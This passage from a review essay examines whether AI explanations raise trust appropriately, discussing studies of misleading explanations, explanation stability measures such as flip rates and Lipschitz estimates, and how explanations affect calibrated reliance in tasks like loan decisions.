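Misleading explanations lowered trust by only 0.19 points among participants with less formal education, compared with 0.56 among those with a bachelor's degree and 0.59 among those with a master's. Trust fell by 0.14 among participants aged 18 to 24 and by 1.07 among those aged 65 and over, though the older group was small. People who began with strong trust in AI showed the largest drop of any level of initial trust, from 5.78 to 4.61, so they were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues also count them among the most vulnerable, because they still trusted wrong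 answers more than other people did. All these comparisons treat each rating as independent although each person gave 40, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Repetition lowered trust modestly, from an average of 4.9 at the start of the session to 4.5 near the end, and whether one explanation was honest made almost no difference to trust in the next. Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2.0 after ten "detected" attacks in a row, compared with 4.1 after one. However, they counted an attack as detected whenever the participant rated it 3 or lower. A person who rates everything low would therefore have long runs of detected attacks followed by more low ratings, without having learned anything. Most people's general trust in AI did not change over the session. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

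### More confidence without more accuracy

If people respond mainly to how an explanation sounds, a well-written one could make them more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern using two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models assessed forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecast and the data behind it, and in some conditions also a short written explanation based on SHAP scores. In an earlier study, explanations from the same process had scored more than 4 out of 5 for quality.

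| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the forecast would change with different inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five past forecasts, with or without text | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

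Only the last difference is statistically significant. The researchers had corrupted the data by giving the model past consumption figures that were wrong for the season, such as low ones in winter. The explanations accurately described which of these figures had driven the forecast, yet they halved readers' chances of spotting that something was wrong. An explanation that is faithful to the model can apparently make a bad forecast look more reasonable.

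Another test used an explanation for a different week as a placebo. Some readers saw the placebo, some saw the right explanation for the forecast, and some saw none. Accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 45.0% with none, with no significant differences. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81, respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The evidence for this is limited, because both increases were small and the one for the placebo narrowly missed significance (p = .051), while the one for the right explanation was significant. The placebo was also not empty in Langer's sense, since it described the same household and model.

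User studies give this view mixed support. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reports that explanations made analysts more confident in their decisions but did not improve their performance or change how often they escalated a case. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that AI advice made people slightly more confident than no advice, but found no evidence that adding an explanation increased their confidence further.

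### Evidence that people react to bad explanations

Spillner and colleagues tested whether convincing but invented explanations make people follow an AI more often, as they should if plausible wording were enough to earn trust. Their 80 participants heard part of each of ten songs from old Eurovision Song Contests, read the lyrics and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own. There was no real AI, and the software picked the guesses so that half were wrong and about half contradicted the participant. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a random line of the lyrics.

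Seven of the 40 people shown bogus explanations switched to the AI's guess at least once, compared with ten of the 40 shown none. This difference of three people is weak evidence that the explanations put people off, and on average both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also made better guesses before seeing them (70% correct compared with 63%), so its members had less reason to switch.

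By contrast, median stated trust was higher with explanations (−0.22) than without (−0.55) on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations' plausibility, most found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the supposed AI had no way of knowing about, but no one remarked on this. None of the differences in switching or in views of the AI was statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence against the view that any convincing explanation earns trust.

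A bird-identification study with 136 people is stronger evidence that an explanation's content matters. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In a similar study of architectural styles, incorrect written explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. If only the presence of an explanation mattered, incorrect ones should have done no more harm than correct ones. But lower accuracy does not show that people lost trust. They may have made mistakes because they believed the incorrect explanations, which would fit the weaker version of this view.

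Participants' confidence in a clinical study is a more direct sign that people notice incorrect explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants who reported a medical finding were most likely to call it definitely present when the AI's advice and explanation were both correct. They were significantly less sure when the advice was correct but the explanation was not. The statistical model used in the wider analysis fitted poorly, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

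People also notice some flaws in explanations of search answers. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024), people rated accurate explanations slightly more useful than inaccurate ones. They often rated answers with no explanation most useful, perhaps because explanations made them more critical. This is some evidence against the strong version of the view.

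Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, then studied trust directly. Participants compared two answers to the same question, one of them deliberately worse, and reported which they trusted more. The answers came from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answer on documents it looks up. Participants then saw the same pair again with truthful explanations, which covered the answers' sources, the support for individual statements or any missing aspects of the topic.

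People favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. This suggests that explanations can direct trust towards answers that deserve it. However, some of the explanations were closer to warnings, including one which stated that the answer had "no traceable origin". People who read that immediately after making a choice may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to reconsider.

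Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Some participants continued to prefer a worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and several dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion. The most important limitation is that every explanation was true. A false label on the better answer might have turned people away from it just as easily, so the study shows that explanations can change trust but not that people can tell honest explanations from dishonest ones. Wang and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence on that question because it varied fidelity itself.

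### Whether prior knowledge explains the difference

These results may differ because explanations persuade people unless they know the subject well enough to catch the bad ones. The best evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that misleading explanations lowered trust by 1.29 points when participants relied on their own knowledge, but by 0.06 when they relied on the explanation. Participants were also much better at catching wrong answers to easy questions than to hard ones. The bird study fits too, since incorrect explanations hurt non-experts most.

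Prior knowledge may also explain why so few people in the Eurovision study changed their minds. They had some feel for the task and had already committed to a guess. But this was true of both groups, so it can't explain why slightly fewer people switched in the group with bogus explanations. In the retrieval study, some participants cited their own knowledge as a reason for their choice, but Łajewska and Balog did not measure that knowledge.

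The age-guessing experiment fits less well. Everyone knows where the face is in a photograph, so participants knew enough to see that the random maps were nonsense. Some did, but trust did not fall significantly. The participant who thought the ages sounded right used prior knowledge to check the model's answer and disregarded the explanation. Fan and colleagues' results may have the same cause, since their misleading explanations always came with wrong answers. Someone who knows the right answer can reject a wrong one without reading the explanation.

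The bail study is harder still to reconcile with this account, because its participants were experts. They knew that race and gender should not affect a bail decision and that earlier failures to appear in court might. This knowledge made them reject the real rules, but it also made the substitute rules convincing. Prior knowledge of the task therefore explains part of the difference. People can use it to recognise wrong answers and unacceptable reasons, but not to determine whether an acceptable reason is the real one. An experienced loan officer would probably question a grade of 48 for an applicant with no debt and a long career. But if the applicant did have high debt, and the model had refused the loan because of religion, the officer's experience would make "high debt" a more convincing explanation.

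## The view that trust depends on stability when inputs change

A loan officer cannot tell from a single file whether "high debt" is the real reason for a refusal, but can correct a typo in the application, run the model again and see whether the reason changes. If it does, supporters of this view argue, the officer should not rely on either explanation. The typo has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay, so either one of the explanations is wrong or the model is sensitive to irrelevant details. Supporters put robustness before persuasiveness because a clearer or more convincing explanation only strengthens people's belief in a reason that may change with the next small edit.

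Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for stable explanations. The first is that an explanation of how the model treats one applicant should also hold for nearly identical applicants. The second is that people often want to use an explanation to predict what would happen if the input changed slightly, for example if the applicant owed a little less. They can do that only if the explanation stays roughly the same as the debt changes.

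Supporters usually claim both that people should not trust an unstable system and that people do lose trust in one. Researchers have measured a good deal of instability but have studied users' reactions to it much less.

### Measuring instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure of how much an explanation changes relative to the input is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after a concept in calculus:

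L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for all x′ within a distance ε of x

E(x) is the list of scores that explains the input x, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. Suppose debt and time in job both run from 0 to 1, and the explanation of one application gives them scores of −11 and −3. A second application differs by 0.03 in debt and 0.04 in time in job, so the two applications are √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 apart. If its scores are −8 and −7, the two explanations are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart, and the ratio is 5 / 0.05 = 100. If the scores had differed by only 0.3 and 0.4, the ratio would be 10. The estimate for the first application is the highest ratio found in a search of its neighbourhood.

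In the experiments, the search could make 200 calls to most explanation methods but only 40 to LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A search can miss the worst case, so the estimates of instability may be too low, especially for LIME and SHAP. Even so, LIME and similar methods were less stable than methods that use the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes). Some inputs, such as the purpose of a loan, can't change by a small amount. For these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only real cases in the data that are close together.

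They use the estimate only to compare methods and don't regard any particular value as ideal. Even these comparisons require some care, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the estimate by ten without making the reasons any less stable.

The instability can come from the model as well as from the explanation method. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, showed that models whose outputs change smoothly lend themselves to stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit for two methods, a variant of LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input. For both, the ratio can never exceed

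g / (2σ)

where g is the size of the model's steepest gradient and σ is how widely the altered copies are spread around the original. Doubling the spread halves the limit. However, widely spread copies describe a broader range of applicants, so the explanation may fit this particular applicant less well. Developers can therefore make an explanation more stable at some cost to its fidelity.

The flip rate is a simpler measure for text. It is the share of inputs whose top-ranked word changes after a small alteration, or "perturbation":

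flip rate = (number of inputs whose top word changes) / (number of inputs)

To rank the words, the software removes each in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen notes about applicants, and it labels the note "Applicant missed two payments" as high risk with a probability of 0.90. Someone then mistypes "missed" as "msised", and the probability drops to 0.80. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

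| Word removed | Probability without it (original) | Importance | Probability without it (with typo) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| missed / msised | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| two | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| payments | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.35** |

The label is still "high risk", but the top word has changed from "missed" to "payments", so this note counts as a flip. If the same happens to 94 notes out of 200, the flip rate is 0.47.

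The flip rate is easy to understand, and it suits the many screens that highlight only a word or two. But it treats a narrow change in ranking the same as a complete reversal. Neither the flip rate nor the Lipschitz estimate measures fidelity. An explainer that gave "high debt" the same score for every applicant would be useless, yet both measures would be 0.

### Workday's study of highlighted words

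Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, has published the largest of these tests. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured flip rates for six language models that sort texts into categories. Two, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, fairly small models that read a whole text and output a label. The other four are decoders, the much larger models behind chatbots, which generate text one piece at a time. To get a label from a decoder, the researchers asked for one and read off the probabilities of the possible answers.

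The texts came from three public datasets of short film comments, news items and full-length film reviews. Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each and altered them in six ways:

- swapping neighbouring letters
- deleting letters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling nearby words
- translating the text into German and back

The study applied six kinds of edit at three levels of severity, which for the letter and word edits meant changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. This made 18 versions of each text, and 200 texts × 18 versions × 3 datasets × 6 models gives 64,800 cases.

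| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | How often the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 98.5% |

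On average, the top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. The encoders almost never changed their label, so they gave the same decision with a different reason nearly half the time. Supporters of the stability view can fairly cite this as their main worry, because a bank that tested only the decisions would have judged the encoders to be more robust. The encoders were also less stable across the five most important words, with an average overlap of 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders (1 means identical sets). When the researchers explained BERT's labels with LIME for 180 of the cases, the top word changed even more often than with their own method (74.4% compared with 58.9%).

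The decoders may be more stable because of their size rather than their design. The smallest decoder has over 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The two Llama models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same family. The flip rate was 0.150 for the smaller model and 0.083 for the larger one.

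The encoders' near-perfect consistency also looks odd. RoBERTa kept its label in essentially every case, even with a fifth of the words removed. An excellent classifier might do that, but so would one that gives every text the same label. Zhang and colleagues don't report any model's accuracy on these texts or say whether they trained the encoders for the tasks. Without that training, differences in importance between words would be close to random, and the top-ranked word would change very easily.

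The decoders could also look stable just because of how the software breaks ties. If a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no measurable difference, all the words tie at zero. The software then follows a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so it could pick the same meaningless word before and after an edit. Zhang and colleagues recognise that very confident models might distort the results, but their check excludes only cases where the label changed, which doesn't rule out ties. They could settle the matter by reporting how often ties occurred.

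The type of edit also matters a great deal. Deleting words produced a flip rate of 0.834 for the encoders and 0.198 for the decoders, and shuffling words produced 0.692 and 0.221. Synonyms and back-translation, which mostly keep the meaning, produced rates of only about 0.03 and 0.02. The view is about changes that should not matter, but deleting words often changes the meaning, as when "Applicant never missed two payments" loses "never". Some flips are also unavoidable. If the software deletes words at random, it will delete the top word itself in up to about 12% of cases, averaged over the three levels, and a different word then has to take its place. The published formula also compares the positions of the top words, so if the software works the same way, deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even when the top word hasn't changed. These problems affect both kinds of model, so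 they don't obviously explain the gap between them. But they make 47% a poor guide to how often a corrected typo would change the reason on an officer's screen.

Despite its title, the study did not measure users' trust. No one read the highlighted words, rated the models or made a decision with them. The closest evidence is a remark about Workday's own work in personnel and financial compliance, where auditors reportedly objected to the encoders' explanations because correcting a typo changed the reason for a risk flag. This is plausible, and auditors are among the few people likely to compare two versions of a file, but the paper doesn't give the number of auditors or files, or any other data on these objections. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model can be "stable yet stably misleading", and want stability checks to complement tests of fidelity.

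### Explanations written in prose

Many systems now explain their decisions in sentences. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations stay stable when the input changes. They asked four language models, the same decoders as in the study of highlighted words, to explain product recommendations to 20 imaginary shoppers. They then altered each shopper's history and asked the models to explain the same recommendation again. The researchers added stray clicks, shuffled the order of events, mixed in products from the shopper's least-used categories, replaced some of the history with different interests, or removed information such as ratings, each at five levels of severity.

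The consistency score runs from 0 to 1 and combines overlap in words and keywords with similarity in phrasing and length. It averaged 0.51 across the four models. Length was the most consistent component (0.71) and phrasing the least (0.38).

A score of 0.51 is hard to interpret because the measure counts shared words, so an explanation that made the same point in different words would score badly. Severe alterations lowered consistency by only 1.7% compared with mild ones, and the averages for the five kinds of alteration all fell between 0.506 and 0.512. If the models were reacting to the shopping history, replacing up to half of it should have made a bigger difference than a single stray click. Much of the variation may therefore be ordinary rewording. Some of it would be justified, because a shopper whose interests have changed should get a different explanation.

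Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, an undated article for business readers, accepts that an explanation should change when the evidence does, but advises companies not to assume that a larger model will give more dependable explanations. The paper on highlighted words seems to give the opposite advice. It recommends the 70-billion-parameter model for audits, at an estimated 636 times the cost of BERT. In that paper, flip rates fell by 44% from the smallest decoders to the largest, while in the shopping study the largest model was only 8% more consistent than the smallest two.

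Most of this difference comes from how the papers express the result. A flip rate of 0.149 means that the top word stayed the same in 85.1% of cases, and a rate of 0.083 means that it did so in 91.7%. Put that way, the largest model was also about 8% more consistent in the first paper:

91.7 / 85.1 ≈ 1.08 (highlighted words)
0.532 / 0.492 ≈ 1.08 (written explanations)

The two figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the scores measure different things. Both studies found that larger models were somewhat more stable, but neither found that size solves the problem. Highlighted words from the smaller decoders were already fairly stable, so a modest gain removed nearly half of the remaining flips. Written explanations from the largest model still scored only 0.53, so a company that bought it for stable explanations probably wouldn't get them.

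### How people react to inconsistency they can see

The view also concerns how people react to instability, and the best evidence on this is about contradictions within a single explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some became less confident when ChatGPT changed its answer, and some became more confident when it repeated the same one. One participant, who saw it date Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, checked the facts over three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Another said "I don't trust it as much" about its inconsistent answers to simple questions.

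The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with an explanation. When the researchers reread the explanations for the 12 wrong answers, they found that three contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

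Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. So a visible contradiction cancelled out the trust that an explanation would otherwise have added. This favours the stability view over the strong version of the view that any explanation increases trust. But participants still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations, and they rated those explanations only slightly worse as justifications, at 5.13 out of 7 compared with 5.59.

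The contradictions were not part of the design, so the comparison depends on three questions that may have differed from the other nine in other ways. The Brazil question, for example, might be easier to doubt than the others even without the population figures. The contradictory texts also contained evidence against the answer. People who divided 213 by 430 learned that the answer was wrong, which gave them a stronger reason to reject it than a feeling that the AI was unreliable. No correct answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether inconsistency would also make people reject good advice.

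In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) come closer to testing the kind of instability this view describes. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The researchers showed each of 19 university students and staff three versions of GPT-4's output: one answer, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with coloured highlights marking similar passages. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each version, and their trust did not differ significantly between versions.

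That result is weak evidence, partly because the sample was only 19 people. Each person also had just one of four questions, and the answers to those questions were inconsistent in different ways. On a logic puzzle about who has an older brother, GPT-4 contradicted itself repeatedly. When asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, it gave the same answer each time but organised its reasons differently. Seeing ten answers should lower trust in the first case and might raise it in the second, so the two effects could cancel out in the average.

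The interviews suggest that this may have happened. One person given the logic puzzle was inclined to trust a single answer but concluded from the ten answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Some people given the Jupiter question said their trust didn't fall, because the main answer stayed the same, and one would not even have checked it on Google. This suggests that people mind a changed answer much more than a changed justification. But these remarks come from a handful of people, and the reasons for the Jupiter answer varied in structure and emphasis without necessarily conflicting.

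Some participants even liked the variation. One person who asked about the invention of the light bulb thought the extra facts in the different answers showed that the model was knowledgeable, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another, who had asked for advice on work and life, trusted a range of answers more because there would always be something to agree with. People would presumably be less happy to get a range of reasons for a loan decision, but supporters of the stability view can't assume that people will see variation as a fault.

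### Explanations and confidence scores that change over time

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, studied how people react as a model's explanations stabilize. They told 17 students about a model learning to classify three-by-three-pixel black-and-white images, which were positive if both top corners were white. The students watched three training sessions of five rounds, and in each session the model got the first three images wrong and the last two right. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations highlighted the two pixels that most influenced the model, which were the two top corners from the fourth round on. In the remaining session, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners.

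| | No explanations | Explanations settle on the right rule | Explanations never settle on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the model had learned the right rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Believed it had learned to classify correctly | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Wanted to test it on ten more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The model's answers were identical in all three sessions, so the difference in trust must have come from the explanations, unless it came from the order of the sessions. The last column shows that most students distrusted the model even though it had just got two images right. Many of them didn't even want to test it further.

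This evidence for the stability view is weakened because the explanations that became stable were also the correct ones. The students knew the rule, so they could see which pixels should matter. They may have trusted explanations that highlighted the corners and distrusted those that didn't. To separate the effects of stability and correctness, the researchers would have needed a session in which the explanations consistently highlighted the wrong pixels. If people look for stability, the students should have trusted that model too. The sample was also small, with 35%, 65% and 12% representing only six, eleven and two of the 17 students. The results may not apply to people such as loan officers, who rarely know the right rule in advance.

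*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a betting experiment that shows how long a loss of trust can last. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. For the control group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy throughout. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with high confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

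The control group bet an average of 7 cents, while the group that saw the five bad answers bet 5 cents. The group that saw the bad answers also made worse judgements, with 78% correct compared with 89%. In a follow-up that varied the number of bad answers, people who saw five were still betting an average of 5.3 cents after the 40th question. Seeing a single bad answer had no statistically significant effect on bets. When the bad answers were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets also fell on the other subject, though by less.

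Five wrong answers in a row would lower trust whatever confidence the AI had stated. But a third group, which saw five correct answers given with low confidence, also bet less afterwards, though the drop was smaller. The AI had made no extra mistakes for this group, so its members seem to have reacted to a change in what the confidence scores meant. This is close to what the stability view predicts. However, a confidence score is not an explanation, and participants could tell that the scores had become misleading only because they learned the correct answer after every question.

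### Whether users notice instability at all

People who see inconsistency react to it at least sometimes. But an officer who reads each file once never sees that the highlighted reason would have been different without a typo. As in the religion case, each version may look sensible on its own. People who see only one version will therefore probably trust an unstable explanation about as much as a stable one, as long as it is plausible every time.

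None of the human studies above tests this directly. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the contradiction was within the text people read. Swoopes and colleagues put the ten answers side by side and asked people to imagine having asked the same question ten times. Teso and Kersting's students saw different images, but they knew which two pixels to look for. Wang and colleagues found that stated trust did not differ between levels of robustness, which is consistent with people often failing to notice.

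An officer could still come across instability by chance, for example when correcting an application and running it again. Suppose the officer reruns 20 of 1,000 files this way. The main reason would change in about nine of them at the encoders' flip rate of 0.47, and in about two at the largest decoder's rate of 0.083. To notice a change, the officer would have to remember the original reason, so even nine changes might go unnoticed in a busy year. An officer who did notice a few, though, could reasonably start to wonder about the other 980 files.

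Unstable decisions are easier to notice if people find out whether each decision was right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when developers update a model that people have learned to work with. Online workers checked 150 imaginary objects for defects with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. They could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves and neither gain nor lose money. Accepting every answer would earn nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

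After 75 objects, some workers got a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had gotten wrong, such as small blue squares, the workers did better than with no update. If it made new mistakes, they did worse than with the old, less accurate version. Part of what they had learned about when to trust Marvin was now wrong.

The researchers measure this kind of stability with a compatibility score:

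compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

In one credit-risk model built on real data, retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved overall performance, but the compatibility score was only 0.66. This means the new version got wrong about a third of the cases that the old one had got right. A loan officer who had learned to trust the old model on those cases would now be misled by the new one.

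This supports the idea that stability matters, though not for the reason supporters usually give. The workers kept trusting Marvin in places where it had changed, and lost money until they learned its new weaknesses. Nobody had warned them, but they could see from the score after each object when they had made a mistake. An officer gets no such score for an explanation. If a borrower later defaults, the bank learns something about the decision, but not whether "high debt" was a stable reason for it.

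Software could make the comparison instead. A bank could have the system rerun each application with a few harmless edits and warn the officer when the main reason changes. Researchers could then run the test that supporters of the stability view need, by giving all officers the same explanations but showing the warnings to only some of them. If trust fell only among officers who saw the warnings, that would mean trust depends on instability that people can see. The interviews about repeated answers suggest that the warning's wording would matter, because some people take several different reasons as a sign that the system knows a lot.

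## The view that trust should follow whether the AI is right

Suppose the bank starts warning its officers when a harmless edit would change the main reason for a decision, and they come to trust the model less. On this view, the warnings succeed if the officers now question mostly the files that the model got wrong. They achieve much less if the officers have become equally suspicious of every file, so the bank can't judge the warnings by the fall in trust alone. Likewise, supporters consider an explanation that raises trust useful only if the extra trust goes to outputs that deserve it.

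An explanation can meet this standard without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights random words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, would meet it because users could tell from the highlights when to trust the system. A faithful explanation can also fail. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, accurate written explanations made forecasts from corrupted data look more reliable.

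### How acceptance affects accuracy

Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 files out of 100, and the officer either accepts its decision or reverses it, which corrects a wrong decision but spoils a right one. Without an explanation, the officer accepts 75% of the right decisions and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanation A raises both rates by 20 percentage points, while explanation B raises only the first.

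| | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Explanation A | 76 | 14 | 90 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Explanation B | 76 | 10 | 86 | 76 + 10 = 86 |

Explanation A earns the most trust, but B leads to the best decisions. A still improves on no explanation, because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong. The officer gains 16 files by accepting more right decisions and loses only 4 by accepting more wrong ones. In general,

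accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of the model's decisions that are right, a is the share of right decisions that the officer accepts, and b is the share of wrong ones. If a and b both rise by d, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the model is right only half of the time, the change is zero, and if it is right less often than that, the extra trust makes decisions worse.

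So when people's accuracy rises with an explanation, they may just be following a good model more often, not getting better at telling good advice from bad. An officer who accepted everything would get 80 files right, compared with 70 without an explanation, but the bank would then not need the officer. An explanation can also help by lowering trust. If it led the officer to accept only 2 of the 20 wrong decisions and still accept 60 of the right ones, total acceptance would fall from 70 to 62, but the officer would get 78 files right instead of 70.

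Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't always produce a right one. An officer setting the size of a loan may see that the model's figure is wrong without knowing what it should be. If the officer finds the right figure in half of these cases, the totals in the last column become 65, 79 and 81. B's lead over A shrinks from four files to two because catching an error helps less when the officer can't always correct it.

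### An early test with confidence scores

Some researchers expected explanations of single predictions to help people judge when to trust a model. For example, if no feature contributes much to a prediction, a chart of the features' contributions may look inconclusive and make people more cautious. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and compared explanations with a simpler aid, the model's confidence in each prediction.

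In the main experiment, 72 people guessed whether individuals in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 people, eight from each of five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants guessed first, then chose between their own guess and the model's. Those who didn't see the confidence scores chose the model about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the scores chose it more often when its confidence was above 80%. The same pattern appeared when participants couldn't see the model's prediction and had to decide whether to delegate to it.

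This is calibrated trust, but it didn't make the final decisions significantly more accurate. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Most people already agreed with the model when its confidence was high, and they were usually struggling too when it was low. A yes-or-no prediction made with 55% confidence is still more likely to be right than its opposite, so a low score helps only people who have information that the model lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to provide such information by telling some participants each person's marital status and leaving it out of the model. This made little difference, perhaps because the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83% compared with 84%).

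In the test of explanations, nine more people saw a SHAP chart with each prediction. Their willingness to choose the model did not vary with its confidence or differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction. With just nine people in each group, though, this comparison could detect only a very large effect. The paper is decent evidence that confidence scores calibrate trust, but its evidence that explanations fail to do so is very weak.

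This view also changes the meaning of a more encouraging result. Lai and Tan found that explanations increased both trust and accuracy in a task about detecting deception. Their AI was right 87% of the time, and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that people had become more willing to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, as with explanation A. With an AI that accurate, each ten-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong answers adds about seven points of accuracy.

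### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ruled out that kind of improvement by making half the AI's answers wrong. They showed high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

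There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another language model
- arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the bank example, false trust is 14% (10 of 70) without an explanation, 16% (14 of 90) with explanation A, and 12% (10 of 86) with explanation B.

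| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Showing people arguments both for and against an answer produced the lowest false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were right. Their figures don't support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, much as explanation B does, and it tied for the highest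 accuracy. They also claim in the introduction that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument resembles explanation A, and even it raised acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones.

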